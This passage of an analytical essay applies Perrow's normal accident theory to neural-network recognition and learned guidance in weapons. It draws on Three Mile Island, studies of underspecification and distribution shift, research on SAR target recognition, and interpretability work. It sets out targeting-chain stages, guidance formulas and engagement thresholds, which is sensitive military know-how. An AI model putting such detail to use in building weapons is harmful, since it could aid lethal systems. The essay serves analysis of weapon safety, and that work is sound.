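# Machine-learning perception and learned control as sources of interactive complexity in weapons

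## Perrow's theory of accidents and the parts of a weapon that can be learned

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies keep having serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and published it in a book in 1984. The theory attributes these accidents to the structure of the system. In some systems, the parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and the effects spread faster than the people in charge can work out what is happening. Small faults that are harmless alone will then occasionally combine into an accident that gets past every safeguard.

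In his 2001 encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow listed weapon systems among the technologies his theory covers, along with aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical plants. When he first wrote about such accidents, engineers wrote the rules in a weapon's software line by line. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data, can now do some of that software's work, such as steering or picking out vehicles in a camera image. This change could add to the unplanned interactions that worried Perrow, move them elsewhere in the weapon, or remove some of them. Its effect depends on what he meant by an interaction and on which parts of a weapon a network can replace.

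### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a small leak, perhaps a cupful of water, probably triggered a false control signal that stopped two pumps in the plant's secondary cooling system, the loop that carries heat away from the reactor's own coolant. Emergency pumps started as they should, but they were pushing water against valves that maintenance staff had shut two days earlier and not reopened. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that might have shown this. Heat and pressure rose in the reactor. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open. Its light on the control panel showed "closed", but the light registered only that the command to close had been sent. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a detailed summary of Perrow's book for a university course, these four failures all occurred within the first thirteen seconds. The relief valve then stayed open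 for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of the core's capacity.

The operators now had contradictory readings. Pressure was falling in the reactor, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that absorbs shocks in the piping. No instrument measured the water level in the core. The operators had been trained to avoid a full pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency injection of water that was keeping the core cool. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) points out that they had to make that choice before anyone could know it was wrong, and that some of the manufacturer's own experts shared their fear of a full pressurizer. More than half the core melted. According to Perrow, all of it might have melted without the insight of a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident. He also stressed that the failures were ordinary. Three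 of the four had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred by itself.

### Two kinds of accident

Perrow sorts accidents by how the failures in them connect. In a component failure accident, one or more parts, units or subsystems fail in a sequence that the designers anticipated. The *Book Review Normal Accidents* quotes the book as saying that system accidents, which Perrow also calls normal accidents, "involve the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures." A single failure is therefore not a system accident, however odd its consequences.

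Perrow applied the test strictly. In 1966, at the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, a piece of zirconium sheet tore loose, blocked the flow of coolant and let part of the fuel melt. A safety committee had insisted on adding the sheet as a precaution, and it did not appear on the blueprints. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, even though the plant was complex and tightly coupled. System accidents are a small minority even in such plants. American nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of them described accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, which makes 15 to 30 a year, or at most one report in a hundred.

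Perrow's 1981 article used a looser definition, under which a normal accident could have a single source if that source led to further events that nobody had anticipated. The later definition rules this out, so it is disputable whether a weapon that merely mistakes one object for another has had a system accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, raise a different objection, that parts can interact unsafely when none of them has failed.

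The word "anticipated" is also hard to apply, even to Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity and escaped damage. An engineer at another utility had anticipated the dangerous sequence and described it in a memo, which reached the regulator sixteen months before the Three Mile Island accident and the manufacturer eleven months before. Perrow replies that complex industries produce far more warnings than anyone can act on, and that the important ones can be identified only in hindsight. If he is right, a sequence counts as anticipated only when it has been incorporated into the design, the procedures and the training of the people on shift. By the same standard, a weakness of neural networks that is familiar from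 research papers may still be unanticipated in a particular missile. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) presents a rival explanation of major accidents alongside Perrow's.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's theory holds that two properties make a system prone to system accidents. Interactive complexity is the extent to which the system's parts can interact in unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected sequences that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow used the two terms almost interchangeably in 1981 but separated them in the book.

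Complexity in Perrow's sense depends on how a system's parts interact, and has little to do with size or sophistication. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) reproduces passages from the book in which Perrow describes the manufacture of fighter aircraft as far from simple and yet linear, his term for interactions that follow an expected order. An unplanned interaction also counts as linear if it is obvious, as when a crane operator sees that a load is about to drop on a boiler. Most interactions in any system are linear, but by his rough figures the share is perhaps 90 percent, instead of 99, in the systems most exposed to system accidents. A trained network could therefore change a weapon's character by adding or removing only a few hidden connections.

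How would anyone recognise such a system? Perrow listed eight indicators of complex interactions.

| Indicator | What it means |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Parts with no working connection sit so close together that trouble in one reaches the other. |
| Common-mode connections | One part serves several others, like a heat exchanger between two cooling loops, and its failure disturbs them all at once. |
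| Interconnected subsystems | Subsystems feed one another, as when a chemical plant warms one stage with waste heat from another. |
| Limited substitutions | People and materials are so specialised that nothing else can stand in for them. |
| Feedback loops | The result of one step returns to alter an earlier step, sometimes by a route that nobody intended. |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Adjusting one control changes the effect of another. |
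| Indirect information | Operators must infer the state of the system from other readings, like the staff at Three Mile Island who had no gauge for the water in the core. |
| Limited understanding | People do not fully know how a process works, so they cannot foresee how it will respond to a fault. |

In one of Perrow's cases, proximity linked a ship's cargo to its engine, although no drawing of the ship showed a connection between them. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

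Common-mode connections bear more directly on software. They allow a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several parts that engineers meant to fail independently. Backups are the usual defence, but Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that the added components were themselves a main source of the trouble. Perrow makes the point more generally in *Normal Accidents*, where he argues that precautions add to a system's complexity and so may help create new categories of accident. Dulac and colleagues find his argument about redundancy compelling but his conclusion too pessimistic, because engineers can also make a system safer by removing interactions.

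In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. Any buffer or substitute has to be designed in, because nobody will have time to improvise one. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other manufacturers' designs. A system can be tightly coupled without being interactively complex, and the reverse is also possible. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when it fails, people may understand the flood and still be unable to stop it. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, so a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. System accidents belong to the corner of Perrow's chart where both properties are high, and he placed military early warning there along with nuclear plants.

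### Processes that work for reasons nobody fully knows

Perrow links limited understanding, the last of the eight indicators, to a distinction between two ways of making things. In fabrication or assembly, people put parts together and can watch them fit. In what he calls transformation processes, such as chemical reactions and nuclear fission, the material changes out of sight, and the staff follow it through instruments. Engineers often develop these processes by trial and error, and sometimes don't know why they work.

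He gives the example of a chemical plant furnace whose start-up procedure assumed that lowering the fuel gas pressure would directly affect the exit temperature. After a catastrophic failure, the plant's engineers discovered that this did not hold at every pressure. When there was more fuel than the air could burn, the surplus passed through unburned and did not change the exit temperature, so an operator who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge how far to cut the pressure. The procedure's earlier success had hidden this gap in what people knew.

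Training a neural network resembles what Perrow called a transformation process more than it resembles assembly. Engineers choose a procedure, run it, and check the product against test data. They can establish that it works on those data without being able to explain a particular output. The comparison is limited, though, because Perrow was writing about physical processes. Nobody can look inside a reactor core during an accident, whereas an engineer can rerun a network on the same input and record every number it computes, but may still be unable to interpret those numbers.

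### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and training is the procedure that sets them. Suppose that an engineer wants to tell tanks from other vehicles by two measurements, the vehicle's length in metres and the heat of its engine on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest possible network computes a sum,

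s = 0.5 × length + 4 × heat − 6,

and converts it into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). That number is the confidence score for "tank". A tank 7 metres long with an engine heat of 0.9 gives s = 1.1 and a score of 0.75. A 6-metre truck at 0.3 scores 0.14.

The 0.5 and the 4 came from training, not from a person reasoning about tanks. The training program starts with arbitrary weights and scores an example that a person has already labelled. It measures how far the score is from the right answer, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. For the tank above, the right answer is 1 and the score was 0.75. One small step raises the weight on length from 0.5 to about 0.517 and barely changes the other two numbers, and the same tank now scores 0.77. After many thousands of such steps, on many different examples, the weights settle.

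Suppose the training examples included only tanks and short trucks, and in service a coach drives past, 12 metres long with a hot engine at 0.9. With the original weights it scores 0.97, well above the real tank. The arithmetic is correct, and the error comes from a distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers trained the network and the inputs it receives in use. The 0.97 is only what the formula yields for a long, hot object. People often read a confidence score as a probability of being right, but this one would match a real frequency only if somebody had checked it against data that included coaches.

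An engineer writing a rule for the same job might have classified an object as a tank if its length was between 6 and 8 metres and its heat was above 0.7. That rule rejects the coach because the engineer thought to include an upper limit on length. Both the rule and the network miss a tank whose engine has gone cold. Anyone can inspect this network's formula, which has only two weights, and spot the missing limit. That is harder with networks that recognise objects in images, which take in raw pixels and have millions of weights.

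### From sensor to steering command

In a weapon that finds its own target, information passes along a targeting chain from the sensor through detection, tracking, classification and the engagement decision to guidance. Engineers can write rules for any of these stages or train a network to perform it. One such weapon is a loitering munition with a heat-sensing camera, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it.

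The camera turns infrared light into a grid of numbers, for example 640 by 512, thirty times a second. The raw grid has flaws, such as pixels that always read too hot. Hand-written software produces a cleaned image by subtracting a stored correction for each pixel. A network trained on pairs of noisy and clean images can produce the cleaned image instead. It may also fill in the kinds of detail that were common in its training images.

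Detection takes that image and produces a list of places where something stands out from the background. The traditional rule compares each small patch with the average of its surroundings and marks it if the difference exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A detection network is trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects. It computes boxes around likely objects directly from the pixels and gives each box a confidence score. Somebody still has to set a threshold, the score below which the software discards a box.

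Tracking matches each box in one frame to the box in the next frame that shows the same object. Its output is a set of tracks, each recording an object's number, position and velocity, for example that object 7 is at a given position and moving north-east at 8 metres a second. The standard hand-coded method is the Kalman filter, which predicts each object's current position and then moves that estimate part of the way towards the new measurement. With a prediction of 100 metres, a measurement of 110 and a correction factor of 0.3, the new estimate is 103. The factor depends on how noisy the engineers believe the sensor to be. A trained network can also compare objects' appearance, so that a truck keeps its number after passing behind a building.

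Classification assigns a label to a track using the track and its image patches. A rule-based classifier tests measured properties against stored ranges, as in the tank example. Similarly, a weapon that homes on radar signals can compare the frequency and spacing of the pulses with a library of known radars. A classification network takes the pixels or the raw signal and gives a confidence score for each of its classes. People make classification mistakes too. Perrow discusses Scott Snook's study of two American fighters that shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather, after flying past to look at them.

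The engagement decision combines the label and the track with limits that commanders have set to determine whether the weapon attacks or holds. If this stage is written as explicit rules, the weapon attacks only when every condition is true: the label is on the permitted list, the score exceeds 0.9, the object is inside the search area and far enough from any protected site, and an operator has consented if the design requires it. A network could rank the candidates instead. Designers can also keep the written rules while every earlier stage is learned, which makes the decision easy to read, but the 0.9 threshold is then only as meaningful as the learned score it tests.

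Guidance turns the target's track and the weapon's own motion into commands for fins or motors, many times a second. A classic written rule is proportional navigation. If the line of sight from weapon to target does not rotate while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. The rule therefore commands a sideways acceleration equal to N × closing speed × rate of rotation, where N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. At a closing speed of 50 metres a second, with the line of sight turning at 0.02 radians a second and N set to 4, the commanded acceleration is 4 metres per second squared. An engineer can see from the equation, without a flight test, that doubling the rate of rotation doubles the command.

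The learned counterpart is a policy, the function that turns what the system senses into an action. Proportional navigation is also a policy in the broad sense, but in learned control the function is a network. No one can label the correct fin angle for every instant of a dive, so training usually uses reinforcement learning. A simulator runs many dives and scores each by its outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the actions in high-scoring dives more likely. Errors in how the simulator models the air, the motors or the target therefore carry over into the network.

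Real designs do not always separate the six stages. A single network can find and label objects in one pass, and in principle one network could turn pixels directly into fin commands. With such a network, there would be no intermediate list of tracks or labels to inspect.

Military users also apply machine learning away from the weapon. Decision aids for staff combine intelligence reports, propose lists of targets or draft plans, and they can do great harm when they are wrong. But their output goes to people, who may have minutes or days to question it and other sources to check it against, so the interactions run largely through an organisation. In onboard recognition, which covers the stages from the sensor to the label, and in learned control, where a policy flies the weapon, a network's output goes straight into the next piece of machinery. The question of how learning affects interactive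 complexity in weapons concerns these two uses. The staff's tools can still affect them, because a target list that one of those tools proposed may become the search area in a munition's memory.

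## What changes inside the software when a trained network replaces recognition rules

Engineers have built radar target recognisers with both written rules and trained networks, so radar is useful for comparing the two. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes an image of the ground from microwave echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. Recognition software then searches the image for vehicles, ships or aircraft. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces how the field moved from features that engineers designed to features that networks learn from data.

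### Two routes to the label "tank"

Zhou and colleagues date the classical radar recogniser to a 1993 proposal by Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre. It works in three stages. Prescreening discards areas that plainly hold no target, discrimination removes false alarms from the remaining patches, and classification names the type of target.

Suppose the ground around one patch has an average brightness of 20, and the prescreening rule keeps anything at least twice as bright. The patch has a brightness of 62, so the rule keeps it. The discriminator finds that the object is 7.1 metres long and 3.4 metres wide, and calculates from its track that it is moving at 8 metres a second. All three values are within the limits that engineers set for armoured vehicles. The classifier then uses template matching, which compares the patch with stored radar images of known vehicles, taken from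 many angles, and scores each for similarity, up to a maximum of 1. The best match is a tank viewed from 40 degrees, at 0.83, while the best truck scores 0.71. The rule accepts the top match if it scores above 0.75, so the output is "tank".

Each of these numbers means something, and a person chose each limit. If the label is wrong, an engineer can trace the error to the stage where it began. The engineer can also test each stage alone, for example by feeding invented lengths to the discriminator. Crews can review written settings too. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) reports that on ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares the parameters for automated behaviour before each deployment, in packages that the captain can activate.

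A convolutional network instead starts by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the brightness values beneath them and adds up the results. A three-by-three filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right detects vertical edges. It gives 0 where brightness is uniform and 120 where the left column covers values of 10 and the right column covers values of 50. Many more layers follow, each applying its own filters to the previous layer's outputs, and the last computes boxes, labels and confidence scores. Training sets all the filters, and most of those in the later layers are much harder to interpret than this one.

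A transformer detector divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer it updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others. It computes the mixing proportions from the image, so the influence of a patch of road on a patch of hull changes from one image to the next.

With either kind of network, an engineer can record every intermediate number and check the final boxes and labels against known answers. But no specification gives the right value for the 300th number in the 20th layer, so nobody can test that number by itself the way they could test a length. Trained networks have not entirely replaced older methods. Zhou and colleagues point out that designers have carried some of those methods over into modern networks, including models of how objects scatter radar waves.

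Written rules also record their programmers' assumptions, whereas a network's assumptions come from its training data. Networks that recognise vehicles in radar images need thousands of labelled examples, and a vehicle's radar signature changes with the sensor and the surroundings, so developers turn to simulators. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) presents a simulator that produces 21,600 synthetic images in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. It also warns that networks trained on the output of simplistic simulators do poorly on real measurements. In such a case the simulator's simplifications have shaped the network's weights, and developers cannot locate their effect by reading the code.

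### Whether weights interact in Perrow's sense

A very small network might only multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the input is 1, a is 2 and b is 3, the output is 6. Raising a to 3 raises the output to 9. If b were −3, the same change would lower the output from −6 to −9. The effect of a therefore depends on b, and in a real recogniser the effect of each weight depends in this way on a great many others. The thresholds in a rule-based chain also combine to produce the final answer, but each keeps its own meaning. Raising the limit on length always admits longer objects, whatever the similarity threshold is.

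Perrow's account partly fits this dependence. In a passage that *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* reproduces, he describes complex interactions as ones that nobody designed into the system or intended, and no engineer planned for one particular weight to cancel another. However, he contrasts them with interactions in an expected production sequence, and a network's layers run in a fixed order, through connections that its designers laid out.

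A system accident also requires several failures, and it is hard to say what would count as a failure inside a network. The course summary *Book Review* explains that Perrow divides a system into parts such as valves, units such as steam generators, subsystems, and the system as a whole. A valve fails when it does not do its job, but a weight has no job of its own, so it cannot fail unless a memory fault alters its value. The smallest component with a stated job is usually the whole network, which is supposed to label tanks correctly. A wrong label therefore counts as one component failure, however many weights contributed to it.

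*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a discussion of the theory with an example from aviation, suggests that the interface between two parts can count as a part. That would not help here, because nobody specified the interfaces between weights either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) avoids the problem by applying systems safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazardous states of the whole system instead of a chain of broken parts. On this view, a failure is a behaviour the system could always have produced, and designers would probably have removed it if they had foreseen it. This fits a network that mislabels a coach well. However, adopting this view means giving up Perrow's distinction between component failure accidents and system accidents, which depends on counting failures.

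Feldman and colleagues hold that the unobserved regions inside neural networks are prone to normal accidents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. Opacity limits understanding, and limited understanding is one of Perrow's indicators of complex interactions. But a normal accident also needs other failures, which must come from elsewhere in the weapon, such as a dirty lens or an outdated map. The network makes these failures more dangerous if people cannot foresee how they will affect its output.

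### Training as a transformation process

Training, like Perrow's transformation processes, is poorly understood. In both, success can hide a false belief about why the process works, as it did for the engineers of the chemical plant furnace.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports a similar problem in radar recognisers trained on MSTAR, a widely used set of radar images of military vehicles. Its analysis used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the inputs that contributed to it, and showed that the networks had learned to rely partly on clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle. Test scores did not reveal this, because the backgrounds in MSTAR are correlated and a network that relies on them can still score well. Networks with different parameters relied on the clutter to different degrees. The general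 problem persists, and the Salsa paper of 2026 still treats the gap between training images and real measurements as a main obstacle for radar recognisers.

The comparison with a chemical process is weaker once training is over. A chemical reaction can run away, but a trained network repeats the same arithmetic on the same input until somebody changes its weights. *Book Review* adds that people usually have a better opportunity to learn from accidents in assembly than from accidents in transformation processes. A trained network is more like assembly in this respect, because an engineer who has kept the input can change one patch of the image or one weight and see whether the error goes away.

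A physical plant, however, can sometimes be kept within bounds by limiting a single temperature, even if the process is poorly understood. After the furnace failure, an engineer at the plant concluded that anything above 900°F was too hot, and that the staff could stay below this limit even before the plant had made all the changes he recommended. The equivalent limit for a network would be to accept only inputs like those in training, but no instrument directly measures that similarity.

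### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Repeating a training run may produce a different recogniser, even with the same data and design, whereas copying a set of rules reproduces the same one. Suppose every training image of a tank shows both a gun barrel and churned mud, and no other image shows either. A small network computes s = a × barrel + b × mud − 2, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and turns s into a confidence score with the formula given earlier. With a = 4 and b = 0, every tank scores 0.88 and everything else scores 0.12. Setting a = 0 and b = 4, or both weights to 2, gives the same results. But a tank parked on clean tarmac scores 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50 respectively. All three pairs of weights fit the training data equally well, so the outcome depends on incidental choices such as the random numbers from which training starts.

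In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. They distinguish this from the problem of misleading data, which should make identically trained networks all go wrong in the same way.

To look for the effect, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, which shared the same pre-training and differed only in their final training. They then ran stress tests on both groups. Some tests used photographs severely degraded by software, and one used ObjectNet, a collection that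 shows familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation among the copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
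| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, but the spread among the ResNet-50 copies was about twenty times as wide on pixelated ones. Copies that did slightly better on ordinary photographs were not reliably better on degraded ones, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the most robust copy. BiT was more accurate throughout, but its copies differed more than ResNet-50's on the contrast test and on ObjectNet.

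The same figures show that the seed is often a smaller problem than the low accuracy all the copies share. On ObjectNet, the average ResNet-50 copy was right about a quarter of the time, and the copies differed in accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. Pairs of copies disagreed on 51 percent of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25 percent of ordinary images from the same classes, but networks that are wrong so often will disagree often anyway. D'Amour and colleagues found that the differences in accuracy on ObjectNet were larger than chance would produce.

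One of their medical tests more closely resembles fitting a weapon with a new sensor. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tried them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more among the copies on this camera than on the standard test set. They also compared the calibration of two copies, meaning how well the confidence scores matched the real frequency of disease. Calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different on the new one. If the same happened with a new infrared camera on a munition, an engagement rule that required a score of 0.9 could admit different objects depending on the random seed used in training.

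D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers must test explicitly for every required behaviour that ordinary testing does not guarantee. For a tank recogniser, that would include testing with images of tanks on tarmac and of mud without tanks. Such tests let developers anticipate weaknesses they would otherwise have missed, but only in conditions that somebody thought to include.

### Taking a network apart

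Engineers would have less need to guess which conditions expose a network's weaknesses if they could find those weaknesses by inspecting the inside of the network. Much of the research on this concerns neurons, the small calculations in a network that each combine their inputs into a single number and pass it on. Ideally, each neuron would represent one thing, such as a wheel or a gun barrel.

Early research found many neurons in trained networks hard to interpret. One neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers studied another image network, InceptionV1, closely but could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023,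 the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the first network's activity into a larger set of "features" that are easier to interpret. Anthropic (2025) described its approach as identifying features first and then working out the circuits through which they interact.

Such translations can mislead. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite cases where sparse autoencoders and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An explanation of a trained network is poor evidence if the same method produces one that looks just as good for a random network. They therefore want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

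In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence. Some of the argument rests on vision models, which matter most for weapons. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used coarser categories, with one neuron covering many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. A weapon developer might therefore be able to choose an interpretable design, although somebody would first have to show that the result holds for infrared and radar images.

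Other findings on vision models are less tidy. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam describes models that represent a rabbit across several dimensions of the network's activity, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Balsam, who works at the same interpretability company as Cammarata, Goodfire, expects researchers to need several tools to interpret a network.

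Most of the other new evidence comes from language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which weakens the case for the translation step. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

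Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron adds the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron mixes unrelated subjects, but it adds the same name to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

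Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, went some way towards the testing that Méloux and colleagues want. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The comparison was with random text, which is an easier task than telling two similar passages apart. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the specialised sections of one language model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They acknowledge that some neurons mix concepts.

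*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, extended the switching-off test to 23 open language models. For the same allowed error, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So each neuron may be readable even as the number acting at once grows with model size.

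For Perrow's question, how neurons combine matters more than whether each one is readable. The staff at Three Mile Island knew what the relief valve and the emergency pumps were for, but the combined effects of the failures still baffled them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

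Readable neurons would still be useful to the developer of a tank recogniser. An engineer could look for a neuron that responds to churned mud, switch it off and run the tests again. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support for this kind of audit in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in language models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original reasons for trying to read networks was to anticipate behaviours that have not yet appeared. This is harder, because researchers describe a neuron from the inputs they have seen activate it, and a weapon in service may meet inputs that nobody has tried.

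## How unusual inputs produce confident errors

A sensor may capture a familiar vehicle from a new angle, on unfamiliar ground, or after an opponent has altered its appearance on purpose. A network processes these inputs the same way as ordinary ones, and it usually has no output that means "unfamiliar".

Suppose a classification network has three classes: tank, truck and missile launcher. Its last layer computes one number for each class, and the softmax formula converts these numbers into confidence scores. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each number, then divides each result by their total. If the numbers are 2 for tank, 5 for truck and 1 for launcher, the score for "truck" is 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.94. Now suppose the weapon's sensor detects a farm tractor, which resembles none of the three classes, and the numbers are −8, −5 and −9. The score for "truck" is still 0.94, because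 softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers, and those are the same in both cases.

The template matcher in the earlier radar example would have rejected the tractor if its best similarity fell below 0.75. Developers can give a network a similar threshold, or a fourth class for "other", but they must then guess which unfamiliar objects to test it on.

### New angles and new sensors

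Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents* that AI systems are especially likely to malfunction under distribution shift, when the setting differs systematically, even if subtly, from the one they were designed for.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, publicly described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile that one sensor viewed at an angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put the program's accuracy at about 25 percent, but said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". An operator who believed the 90 percent figure would expect about 10 of every 100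 labels to be wrong, when about 75 would be wrong.

The case shows that such a gap can occur, but it is weak evidence of how often. It rests on one officer's spoken summary, in which he did not say how many images were used or how accuracy was defined. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which change caused the gap.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) isolated the effect of angle using ATRNet-STAR, a large collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The images were taken at depression angles (the angle at which the radar looks down at the ground) of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Networks trained at one angle were 83 to 89 percent accurate on other images from that angle. Their average accuracy dropped to 58 percent on images taken 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees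 away and 26 percent at 45 degrees away, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing.

Training on more angles did not help when Shaya kept the total number of training images fixed. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained on one, two or three angles all averaged 56 to 58 percent. Performance depended on how close the nearest training angle was. More angles might still help if developers also used many more images at each angle, but Shaya did not test this.

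Military developers often cannot get enough training images. Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to obtain than the pictures of pedestrians that carmakers use. A recogniser's training data may therefore cover common vehicles well but include too few examples of the rare ones that matter most. Shaya imitated this by training networks on all 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, these networks recognised the other ten types only 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for networks that had trained on no vehicles at that angle.

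Showing a network some vehicles from a new angle made it worse at recognising others. It labelled almost 90 percent of the images of the ten missing types as vehicles it had been shown from that angle. Shaya's explanation is that the look of the angle had become a cue. Accuracy on the 30 well-covered types was 69 percent, so a tester who tried only those would have found the network fairly capable. Shaya calls the errors confident, but the experiment recorded only labels, not confidence scores.

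### Shortcuts through the background

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as the churned mud in the earlier example of the tanks. Researchers have known for two decades that the MSTAR images make this likely. Shaya's literature review begins with work from 2004 and 2005, which found that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting ground clutter that the training and test images shared. In 2018, a network trained on clutter alone identified more than 40 percent of the vehicles, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. In a 2021 study, researchers removed the clutter from a trained network's input, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as far as when they hid the vehicle instead.

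Shaya repeated the test with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and extended it to ATRNet-STAR. Shaya trained separate copies of the network on whole images, on images with a blank square over the vehicle, and on images blank everywhere except in a square over the vehicle. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
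| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

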